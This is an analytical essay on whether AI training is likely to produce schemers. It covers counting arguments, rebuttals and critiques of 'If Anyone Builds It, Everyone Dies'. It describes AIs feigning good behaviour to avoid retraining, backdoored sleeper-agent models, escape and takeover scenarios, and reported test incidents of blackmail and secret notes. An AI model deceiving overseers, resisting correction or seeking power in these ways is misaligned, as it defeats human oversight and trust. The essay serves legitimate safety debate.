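He puts the chance at about 25% for a system somewhat more capable than people that pursues goals coherently and has situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and how its developers are training it. He assumes that they train it on long and varied real-world tasks with ordinary methods, including rewards for answers that people rate highly.

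Much of his concern comes from a counting argument. He accepts Garfinkel's point that such arguments go wrong when they ignore how people select among the possibilities, so the one he discusses counts only the goals that would survive training.

### The strict and hazy versions

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. A system that scores well without scheming has to want something quite specific, such as the coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with the coins, like round gold objects. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whether it involves paperclips, staples or happiness. If it understands its situation, it may conclude that collecting coins now will keep its developers from changing its goal and leave it free to pursue that goal later. Far more goals lead to collecting coins in this way than in any other.

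The strict version of the argument treats every goal that fits the training as equally likely, as Krakovna and Kramar did with reward functions. On that assumption, a schemer is by far the most likely result.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because training might favour one whole class of system over another. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Counting restaurants gives a 91% chance of Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and someone who knows nothing about his tastes might do better to start closer to even odds between the cuisines.

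Training can also overcome a very large imbalance in the count with relatively few adjustments. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals, about 10^30, for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each small adjustment to the network could rule out half of the remaining schemer-like goals, 100 adjustments would cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may include more than a million. This helps only if training pushes against scheming. Since a schemer also scores well, that push has to come from some disadvantage of being a schemer.

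One possible disadvantage of scheming is the extra reasoning it requires. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking when to stop. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that deciding to scheme takes ten of the 10,000 steps a network can perform in sequence, or 0.1% of them. A schemer's goal might be simpler to store, but he estimates that this would free at most a millionth of the network's capacity. His best guess is that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it, though both effects could be too small to matter.

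Carlsmith does find one version persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility should get "substantive weight". The number of goals that lead to a possibility still affects how much weight he gives it, but he doesn't convert that number into a percentage. For example, a model might also perform well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but he wouldn't give that much weight because so few goals lead to it. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", and wonders in a footnote whether it persuades him only because the people around him take scheming seriously.

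He writes that something like the hazy version accounts for a decent portion of his 25%, and that counting underlies much of the rest of the case for expecting schemers, but he doesn't divide the figure among his arguments. He also describes the hazy version as a move towards "agnosticism rather than conviction" about what training favours.

### Four-digit addition

Three months later, Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post on the AI Optimists blog, that an argument of the same form leads to the absurd conclusion that neural networks never generalise to examples outside their training data.

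Their example comes from an experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each thing the network might learn is like an answer sheet with one answer for each possible problem.

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible addition problems | 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 |
| Possible sums (0 to 19,998) | 19,999 |
| Possible answer sheets | 19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828 |
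| Problems used in training | 992 |
| Answer sheets that get all 992 right | 19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 |
| Answer sheets that get every problem right | 1 |

The 992 training problems leave 99,999,008 answers open. An answer sheet chosen at random from those that fit the training would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each unseen problem right, so it would get about 5,000 right out of nearly 100 million. Belrose and Pope report that the share of sheets with more than half of the unseen answers right is too small for standard software to compute. A calculation using logarithms gives roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Anyone who treated the sheets as equally likely would be almost certain that the network would fail on new problems, but such networks do generalise.

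Networks can learn solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than guessing on new data. Their weights were also close to those of an ordinary network that got 98.5% of the new examples right. Ordinary training regularly finds a good solution with a great many bad ones nearby, so its result can't be a random pick from the solutions that fit the training data.

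Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probability when you have no reason to favour any of them. They object that the result depends on how you divide up the outcomes. For example, a falling die could in principle come to rest at any angle, but it almost never balances on a corner, so it would be wrong to give every angle equal probability.

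Bertrand's paradox, one of the puzzles they mention, shows the trouble. The task is to find the probability that a random straight line drawn across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random on the edge, 1/2 if you pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. The answers differ because each method treats different things as equally likely.

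Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails for the same reason. There also seem to be many ways for a network to overfit, meaning that it memorises its training data and learns nothing general. Many researchers were once persuaded that networks would therefore overfit, but they were wrong.

A defender could answer that goals differ from answer sheets because a system's goal causes its behaviour, and perhaps it makes sense to spread probability evenly over causes but not over their effects. Belrose and Pope reject the assumption behind this answer, that an AI stores a goal in one place and has a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is stored there. They expect training to produce many habits that apply in different contexts, and they think "goal" is a label people attach to the pattern afterwards. They imagine a hospital system that drafts many plans for an operation and picks the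 one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it drafted more plans, they argue, it would start choosing useless ones, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than plotting to blackmail the hospital's managers.

In his reply, Carlsmith agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in this loose sense. But people sometimes act on an explicit goal, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and he thinks an AI that planned that way would have a goal in a stronger sense. The hospital example is also a single choice from a list, so it is weak evidence about a system that works on a project for weeks, revises its plans and notices obstacles.

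Belrose and Pope conclude that people should give very low credence to scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems, "perhaps 0.1% or less".

### What should one count?

Carlsmith thought the hazy argument survived the objection based on overfitting. He imagined that Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and also 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Last week Bob played golf. Counting the options would have wrongly favored the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this is much evidence about which kind of restaurant Bob will choose, and he would still give Chinese food a hefty probability. Similarly, someone who did not yet know whether neural networks overfit would have been right to take the possibility seriously, and learning that they don't overfit need not settle which goals they acquire.

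This comparison slightly overstates Carlsmith's case, because golf and dinner have little in common, while learning addition and acquiring a goal both depend on which solutions training favours among those that fit the data. Carlsmith allows that if Bob had sought out Mexican food in another town full of Chinese restaurants, that would be real evidence about his dinner. So he asks for a description of what training favours that explains the success with addition and also predicts that training won't produce schemers. An obvious candidate is that training favours simple solutions, but some people expect schemers because they could have simpler goals.

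Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Carlsmith cites for the counting argument, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He agreed that counting functions, such as the answer sheets, leads to the false prediction about overfitting. He said a valid argument counts the different ways to implement each function, and that simple functions have more of them.

Suppose that every program is 30 bits long and the data points lie on a straight line. A program that draws the line needs ten bits and ignores the other 20, so 2^20 programs draw the same line. A program that memorises the points needs 20 bits to store them, and its last ten bits set the curve everywhere else, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, of these programs, each with a different curve. The memorising curves therefore outnumber the line by 1,024 to one, but the programs that draw the line outnumber the programs that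 memorise by the same ratio. Neural networks resemble these programs in that many different settings of their internal numbers, or parameters, produce the same behaviour.

This is a good reply to the addition example because it shows that counting the right things can predict generalisation, but it doesn't show that the right count favours schemers.

A week after Belrose and Pope's essay, Turner pressed this point in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Turner, who by then regarded his own power-seeking theorems as irrelevant counting arguments, did not see what Hubinger could be counting. Counting parameter settings would require an estimate of what share of the possible settings produces schemers, and Hubinger had agreed that nobody understands that space well enough to make one. Counting programs weighted by their length would mean relying on the Solomonoff prior, a rule for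 an idealised reasoner that halves a program's weight for each extra bit. No computer can fully calculate this prior, and Turner thought it had even less to do with neural networks than counting functions did.

Hubinger answered that he had used the theory about programs only to show where Belrose and Pope's reasoning failed, not as his reason for expecting scheming. That is fair, but it leaves the scheming argument without a count. The line wins in the 30-bit example because of two made-up lengths, 10 and 20 bits, and nobody has measured the corresponding lengths for an honest model and a schemer.

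Hubinger also cited an experiment in which he and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger. Later safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. He took this as strong evidence that training would not automatically remove deceptive reasoning. A critic replied that the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose, so the result provided little evidence about deception that a model develops by itself. The experiment is better evidence about whether scheming would persist through safety training than about how likely it is to arise.

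Another reader pointed out that networks did not always generalise well. Engineers presumably met plenty of overfitting before they found methods that prevent it, so an early prediction of trouble would have been right. Similarly, nobody yet knows how to prevent scheming. A footnote in Belrose and Pope's essay gives this some support. Their claim that wider networks never generalise worse than narrow ones holds when engineers adjust the starting values and the training step size in a particular way as the network grows.

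The analogy with overfitting doesn't show that trial and error would solve scheming too. An engineer can detect overfitting in minutes by testing the network on new examples, but a competent schemer would pass that test.

### How much the rebuttal removes

That difference also limits what the addition example can show about likelihood. An overfitted network and a good one give different answers to new problems, so success on new problems is strong evidence about which kind training produces. An honest model and a schemer give the same answers to ordinary new problems and differ only when the schemer sees a real chance to gain power. The success of networks on ordinary test questions therefore refutes the assumption that training chooses at random, but it gives little evidence about whether training produces honest models or schemers.

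Turner says that he has not shown scheming to be impossible and has only removed a common support for expecting it. He adds that without that support the probability "plummets". This follows for people who would have thought scheming very unlikely if they had never met the counting argument. Several readers of the memo asked why they should start there. One of them agreed that enlarging today's language models and lightly training them on human ratings probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%. Another observed that parents raise children by something like the same method, and some children turn out to be accomplished liars. (Someone else replied that children learn from rewards that evolution built into their brains, so the comparison is poor.)

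Belrose and Pope also briefly give some positive reasons to think scheming unlikely. Deep networks behave like a collection of shallower ones, which may make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to build. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Unlike the addition example, these are reasons to think that training disfavours schemers in particular. The first reason applies mainly to what a network can do in a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning can build chains of any length, although its developers may then be able to read them.

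Belrose and Pope also say that nearly all arguments for taking scheming seriously depend on the principle of indifference. Carlsmith describes one that depends on it much less. A model might pick up a long-term goal early in training because pursuing that goal happens to earn good scores. Once it understood its situation, it would have a reason to protect the goal by continuing to score well. The number of possible goals makes this story easier to believe, but the story requires the model to acquire the goal before it understands its situation. Evidence about that order would support or weaken the story whether or not one accepts the principle of indifference.

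Carlsmith's 25% applies only to capable, goal-directed systems that understand their situation, while Belrose and Pope's 0.1% applies to future AI systems in general. If both figures describe the share of systems that scheme, they are compatible as long as no more than one system in 250 meets Carlsmith's conditions. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what kinds of systems companies will build.

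Turner's memo does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. A reader asked about training a powerful AI for a very long time on tasks where only the outcome is rewarded, until it learned to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, because people who train for agency may well get it, though it was not obvious to him that disaster would follow by default. Developers now reward models for outcomes much more often, for example in mathematics and coding, so Turner's reassurance about lightly trained language models covers less of current practice than it did in 2024.

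### After 2024

Readers on the forum LessWrong were still reviewing Belrose and Pope's essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. One reviewer disliked much of it but gave it a "very grudging" nine points for its central observation about generalisation, then cut the score to one after reading a reply from Steven Byrnes.

Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are the same consideration. An instruction that stops after "the goal is" is shorter than one that ends with "helpfulness". A system with the shorter instruction would take its goal from whatever came next in its memory, which could be anything. The training data wouldn't correct this, because a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal.

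One objection is that a schemer needs to plan long-term and keep track of two stories at once. Byrnes accepted that a typical network can't do that, but argued that anyone asking about powerful AI has already assumed a system that can. This assumption can reverse the result. Suppose an honest goal takes 20 more bits to specify than an arbitrary one, and the reasoning behind scheming takes 30 bits. If honest systems can do without that reasoning, they outweigh schemers by 2^10 to one. If every powerful system has it anyway, the 30 bits cancel out and schemers outweigh honest systems by 2^20 to one.

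So the result depends on how much of a schemer's reasoning an honest system of equal ability would also have, and on whether training weights solutions in this way at all. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considered a similar gap of at most 50 bits and dismissed it as negligible in a network with a trillion parameters. That is reasonable if training mostly selects whatever scores best. If training behaves more like a draw weighted by simplicity, a 50-bit gap changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15.

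The reviewer also brought up CoinRun, a game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, although countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes replied that the CoinRun agent is far too simple to scheme, so its good behaviour shows little about systems that could. He was also unsure that scheming of this kind was a good way to think about the best current language models. He accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom if such scheming can be ruled out on other grounds.

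Another exchange was about whether a weighted count is still a count. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet anyone can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The reviewer asked what the counting adds once simplicity decides the weights. A defender replied that everyone calculates probabilities by multiplying numbers by weights, and that under every reasonable weighting he could think of, most of the goals that fit are still not the ones people want. Nobody has checked that judgement about weightings against real training. The same question applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there are many ways to perform well in training.

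Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares these arguments with the creationist claim that a working protein could never arise by chance. Evolution usually makes new proteins by modifying existing ones. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, so few changes separate them. AI developers likewise start from human writing and their existing systems.

This rules out a random draw, but it is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's argument, which already assumes that training selects hard for good performance. Selection by appearance can also produce good imitations. For example, reed warblers throw out eggs that don't look like their own, and the cuckoos that use their nests have evolved eggs that resemble the warblers' eggs.

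In May 2026 another LessWrong writer used Bertrand's paradox to argue that nobody can predict an advanced AI's goals by counting until they know something about the process that produces them. Unlike Belrose and Pope, this writer thought counts provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers actually train their systems. A reader objected that anyone who would accept a lopsided bet on humanity's survival has some probability in mind, so refusing to give one is not an option. The writer conceded that such bets reveal a rough range of probabilities, but would not bet at anything close to even odds.

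## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its critics

The best-known argument that disaster is close to certain is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its central prediction is that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (reproduced in *IABIED Book Review*, a reader's summary). Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for the general public and put their answers to objections in a long online supplement, though they say in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers the entire core argument.

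Much of the book consists of parables and invented stories. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, restated the argument as three premises:

1. AI systems made with anything like current techniques will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such a system most wants is a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
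3. A superintelligent system of this kind will be able to take over the world and get what it wants.

An argument with three premises can make its conclusion nearly certain only if each premise is nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI takeover is plausible and reports that Yudkowsky puts its probability at more than 98%. For three premises to support even 98%, their probabilities must average about 99.3%.

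### What orthogonality is for

None of the three premises follows from orthogonality. In *Orthogonality*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the thesis to answer people who expect a clever machine to drop a pointless goal. They repeat the argument Yudkowsky had already made about paperclips, with tiny titanium cubes as the example instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares then say that none of this shows how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal. They make their claim about that in chapter 4, and write that it "isn't related to the orthogonality thesis". Few advocates have separated the two claims so clearly.

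They are less careful on the supplement's page about instrumental convergence. They write that a superintelligence could in principle have any ultimate goal, and in the next sentence that "in practice" current methods can produce an enormous variety of goals, which researchers can hardly predict or shape. A hurried reader could easily mistake the second claim for a consequence of the first.

### Why training would leave strange drives

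Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its makers train it. Someone can be unable to predict those preferences and still be confident that they won't match ours, just as the holder of one lottery ticket in ten million can be almost certain of losing without knowing which ticket will win.

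We can be confident that a given lottery ticket will lose because the draw doesn't favour any ticket. If the organisers had spent months trying to make one particular ticket win, its chances would depend on how good they were at it. So the premise needs evidence that training does little to favour the goals developers want.

Some of the evidence is a counting argument. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, argues that many possible goals could lead an AI to play a friendly character, and that most of them would end badly if the AI pursued them hard. It adds that an AI playing a grizzled sea captain doesn't become one, so an AI that acts friendly may not be kind underneath. The counting argument has the same weakness as the strict argument for scheming. Neural networks do well on new examples, which shows that training doesn't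 choose evenly among everything that fits the training data.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same objection using the example of home-made cookies. The three are founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say their work will destroy the world. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and most of the possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous. People still eat the cookies unless they have particular evidence of a plot.

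The example shows that counting possible goals is a poor reason for suspicion. But people trust the colleague because humans have had countless chances to poison their colleagues and have hardly ever done it. There is no comparable record of AI systems that could have taken over the world and did not.

Yudkowsky and Soares also list incidents that they think fit their theory of "alien drives". In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and left itself secret notes. xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, even though they readily say in other conversations that doing so is harmful.

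Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is rare, and that it is human, since Hitler was a real person. The supplement includes stranger cases. Two chatbots left to talk to each other can drift into gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay thought the quarrel over the word "alien" was a distraction, because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. The argument for disaster requires only that an AI have drives that leave no room for us, and some very human drives would leave none.

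Carlsmith's better complaint is that people worried about alignment often treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of more such incidents as evidence that it is easy. Suppose a new model has a 60% chance of causing some scandal if the alien-drives theory is true, and a 20% chance if AI is easy to make nice. Someone who starts at even odds between the two theories should put 75% on alien drives after a scandal, and 33% after a launch without one.

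Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer. Developers repeatedly train chatbots to seem pleasant, so either theory would lead you to expect pleasantness in ordinary conversation. This doesn't explain good behaviour in odd situations that the training did not cover. Yudkowsky and Soares say those are the situations to look at, so they should count the good results there as well as the bad ones.

### The analogy with evolution

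*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies most on the example of human evolution, in which natural selection for reproductive success produced creatures that want other things.

| | Natural selection | AI training, as Yudkowsky and Soares see it |
|---|---|---|
| What the process rewards | Leaving more copies of one's genes | Outputs that score well |
| How it works | It keeps small changes that help, whatever the creature wants | It keeps small changes that help, whatever the system wants |
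| What grows inside | Appetites, such as those for sex and rich food, that usually led to surviving children | Drives that usually lead to good scores |
| What happens when the creature gains power | Birth control, falling birth rates and ice cream | Something nobody intended |

The bottom right cell of the table is the prediction, and the other cells give the reason for it. The human case shows that strong selection for a result need not produce a creature that wants that result. How often this will happen in AI training depends on how similar training is to natural selection.

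Evolution and AI training differ in what the thing being shaped can understand. As Garfinkel noted, a chimpanzee can't want to spread its genes if it has no idea what genes are. Carlsmith adds that AI systems learn from human writing, and so acquire concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early on. A system can understand honesty without caring about it, but having the concept makes it possible for training to target honesty itself.

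Evolution and training also differ in how finely they can adjust a mind. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution could change only genes, which contain nothing a person learns in their lifetime, while training directly changes every connection in the network. They think training resembles a human upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

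Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference and draw the opposite lesson from it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also in the supplement, they note that our genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes. (Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much.) They argue that evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into that space. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the shortest instructions for looking like a friend were instructions for being one. An AI has room to store a vast number of patterns of friendly talk, so training can make it look like a friend without making it one.

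*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same supplement, extends the argument to kindness in general, which it traces to shortcuts evolution took at one stage of primate history.

This answer is ingenious, but it makes their analogy less useful. If people turned out kind mainly because of a bottleneck that AI training lacks, the human case is a weaker guide to AI training in other respects too. The picture of a huge store of patterns is also hard to reconcile with the fear of an AI that schemes and makes long-term plans. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the language models of 2024 were large collections of fairly shallow patterns, and they expect the danger to come from later, deeper systems.

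### Breeders and tigers

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to chapter 4, compares AI training to animal breeding because developers choose the training data, test the result and change what they dislike. Nobody guided human evolution this way, so nobody foresaw contraception and bred a stronger desire for children into early humans. The reply describes training as even more precise than breeding.

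Paul Christiano had earlier used the comparison to argue that breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely produce both, at least up to the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought, it might break down only at a level of ability far above ours.

A staff member at Yudkowsky's institute, responding in a personal capacity, argued that developers can select only for what they know how to check, and that nobody knows what their checks miss. The staff member gave the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't tell orange from green. Selection by deer made tigers hard for deer to see but left them conspicuous to humans. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal and a clear aim, produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe.

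The pug is a worse example of hidden traits than the tiger. Breeders can hear pugs wheezing but kept breeding them because buyers liked their faces. The pug better illustrates the danger of commercial pressure, which may apply to AI companies too.

People who inspect a system can remove the faults they see, and they see more every year, though as the tiger example shows, an inspection won't reveal a fault that appears only when the system has real power over them. But a critic in the same exchange pointed out that developers can specify billions of examples of what they want, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. The critic thought the difficulty was knowing which examples to choose. On that view, developers might get better at choosing them, and the chance of success should be measured rather than assumed to be tiny.

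Some readers dispute the analogy's account of humans. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that our species is on course to be the most successful ever in evolutionary terms, and that people have had some form of contraception for at least 5,000 years. This is true of the past, but the analogy concerns what people do as their technology matures, and birth rates have fallen in the richest and most technically advanced countries. Still, billions of people want children for their own sake, so humans have kept some of what evolution selected for.

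### Whether strange goals leave room for people

The second premise depends on instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as one of the easier things to forecast. They write on the supplement's convergence page that a new superintelligence might care about "ten million strange things", and that happy, free human beings would not be the best way to serve any of them. Of the usual instrumental goals, they call stopping people from building a rival superintelligence urgent, because people rather than the machine would control the deadline.

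Yudkowsky and Soares use a dialogue between two birds to address the hope that such a machine would spare us because leaving the Earth alone would take almost none of its resources. The birds' species finds it deeply correct to have a prime number of stones in a nest. The young bird thinks that rich, star-travelling aliens could easily build correct nests. The other replies that the aliens would not care about correct nests at all, rather than merely giving them a low priority.

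That works for aliens who had never heard of correct nests. It is less obvious for a system trained mostly on human writing, which would shape its millions of wants. Some of those wants will probably involve people. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a want involving people need not be good for people, since artificial partners might better satisfy a want for pleasing conversation. That is plausible for many such wants, but the premise is that practically none of them would protect us, and the book offers little support for this beyond the claim that most goals wouldn't.

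Carlsmith objects to the premise on different grounds. He agrees that an AI steering the far future as hard as it can toward even slightly wrong values would create a world almost worthless to us, but he doesn't think anyone should build one. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, and he thinks their refusals can be good enough without being perfect. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes on doctored pictures that no human would make, but people can still rely on them for many purposes.

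According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI which accepts correction is the better target for now, but they expect that attempt to fail too. An AI with some long-term aim of its own could look for the nearest route to power that its rules don't forbid. Carlsmith takes this seriously and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien systems smarter than people to turn down power. He also worries that strange motives would make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new conditions. He was about to start work at Anthropic when he wrote this, and said he was speaking only for himself.

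### One try

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can't learn from their mistakes with superintelligence the way they did with planes. They argue that people can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas then have to work the first time on an AI that would succeed if it tried.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They argue that AI systems will go through a long middle period in which, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and people could observe faults and fix them. Similarly, families who enhanced their children's intelligence over many generations would have time to notice problems. Barnett and colleagues say OpenAI made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

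*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had anticipated the point about speed with a story about dragons. In the story, people who enslave young dragons gain nothing from their growing up slowly, because the adults will agree to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that, however gradual the progress, there will be a first time that some AI system could win against humanity. But gradual progress affects how much people know by then. If the last system that couldn't win closely resembles the first that could, a good record with the earlier system is decent evidence about the later one. It would be much poorer evidence after a sudden jump.

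Yudkowsky and Soares's side has cited the evolution of human abilities as a precedent for such a jump. Pope (2023) replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities jumped because culture began to preserve what each generation learned. In other animals, nearly everything learned in a lifetime is lost at death, and genes change only slightly from one generation to the next. AI training already preserves what is learned, so Pope does not expect a similar jump.

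### The charge that nothing could prove them wrong

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of using a method closer to theology than to science, saying that they neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute. The chapter on misalignment has a dialogue of about 800 words between aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink, but effectively no research on real systems. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, not for an existing evil superintelligence as proof.

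Carlsmith's reconstruction shows that the argument's premises can be set out, so the complaint about clarity is partly about presentation. The theory is harder to defend against the complaint about testability. Barnett and colleagues think it most naturally predicts that we would sometimes catch today's AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do. This is unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a system to try to kill everyone only when it could succeed.

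A supporter reposted the essay on the EA Forum, where the replies mostly defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. One reader said that insisting on a single kind of evidence was a mistake Yudkowsky had described years before. Another argued that dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers produce it in a laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Elsewhere, a defender answered the point about training every connection directly, writing that training data don't determine a system's values, however finely developers can adjust the system.

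These replies are right that a logical argument can be good evidence. But its conclusion is only as well supported as its premises, and logic alone cannot establish a premise about machines such as "training leaves values open". One reader who sympathised with Barnett and colleagues noted that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not have changed their minds if none of the listed incidents had happened. If so, the incidents illustrate their view but do little to support it.

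### Amodei's charge

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers published on 26 January 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei rejects the view that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek control. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

In the usual argument for that view, as Amodei describes it, developers train a model on many kinds of task, and gaining power helps with all of them. The model learns the general lesson that power is useful, applies it to the real world and takes power from people. Amodei says that this "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". In his experience, people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often clean stories about AI turn out wrong.

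He singles out the hidden assumption that a model pursues a single narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than that. A model picks up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text it learns from, and later training mostly selects among them.

Amodei's criticism fits the book only in part. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants ten million strange things, not one that has a single goal, and their argument doesn't require the model to have learned a general lesson about power. It does require a system that pursues its wants hard enough to remake the world, and Amodei doubts that models will do this in the clean way the theory supposes. The comparison with an actor playing a sea captain is also weaker if a trained character decides how the model acts. An actor is a separate person from the role, and nobody has shown that a model has a separate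 self behind its character.

Both sides stress that training is unpredictable. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the result will almost certainly be bad, while Amodei infers that nobody can be that sure. His inference is safer, because unpredictability alone is a reason to avoid forecasts near 98% as well as those near 2%.

Amodei still calls misalignment a real risk, though he denies that it is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". He thinks some of the odd behaviour that training produces will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might imitate rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game that it wins by eliminating everyone else.

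He also gives reasons to doubt two common reassurances. AI systems may not keep one another in check, because companies train them with similar methods, which could fail together. Tests before release may miss a fault, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's essay good in many ways but objected to the word "doomerism" as a slur on people rather than an answer to them. A reader of Mowshowitz's piece on LessWrong asked how Amodei could ever find the stronger evidence of danger he wants before governments take much more drastic action. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, the early systems are mostly well-behaved and only a later generation turns against its makers. In a world like that, the evidence wouldn't exist until shortly before people needed it.

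This is a strong argument for acting under uncertainty. It gives no reason to think that the actual world is like the story.

### Predictions and illustrations

The book and its supplement mix forecasts with things the authors made up to help readers imagine them. The table sorts some of both.

| Passage | What kind of claim it is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence by current methods | Prediction with a condition | A superintelligence that leaves people alive, or good evidence against one of the premises |
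| A mature AI's preferences will be strange and unlike ours | Prediction about training | Developers who can reliably forecast how new models will act under unfamiliar pressure, and get the behaviour they intended |
| A superintelligence will want to survive, gain resources and prevent rivals | What the authors call a fairly easy forecast | Highly capable agents, working on long projects, that pass up safe chances to gain power |
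| It hides a copy of itself in a solar-powered trailer in a desert | Exercise in imagining its options | Nothing, since the authors don't forecast this particular step |
| The stories about the AIs Sable and Mink | Fiction | Nothing |

The division between the columns isn't always clear. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the trailer as an exercise in taking the AI's point of view, but the same list has the machine build secret factories and remove people's ability to interfere. They end the list by saying that a superintelligence is likely to converge on all these classes of action. So although the trailer is an illustration, escape and secrecy are predictions, and they depend on the premises about goals.

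Yudkowsky and Soares say that watching a mind in strange and high-pressure conditions shows what it will pursue. They also note that no company has managed to prevent "jailbreaking", the use of odd prompts to make a model break its rules. Good behavior in such conditions, or success in preventing jailbreaking, would count against the alien-drives theory. But they add that lessons from today's models may not carry over to superintelligence, which might rewrite itself or come from a new kind of algorithm. This caution is reasonable, and it applies equally to the blackmail and cheating on their list.

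## Which goals training and competition favour

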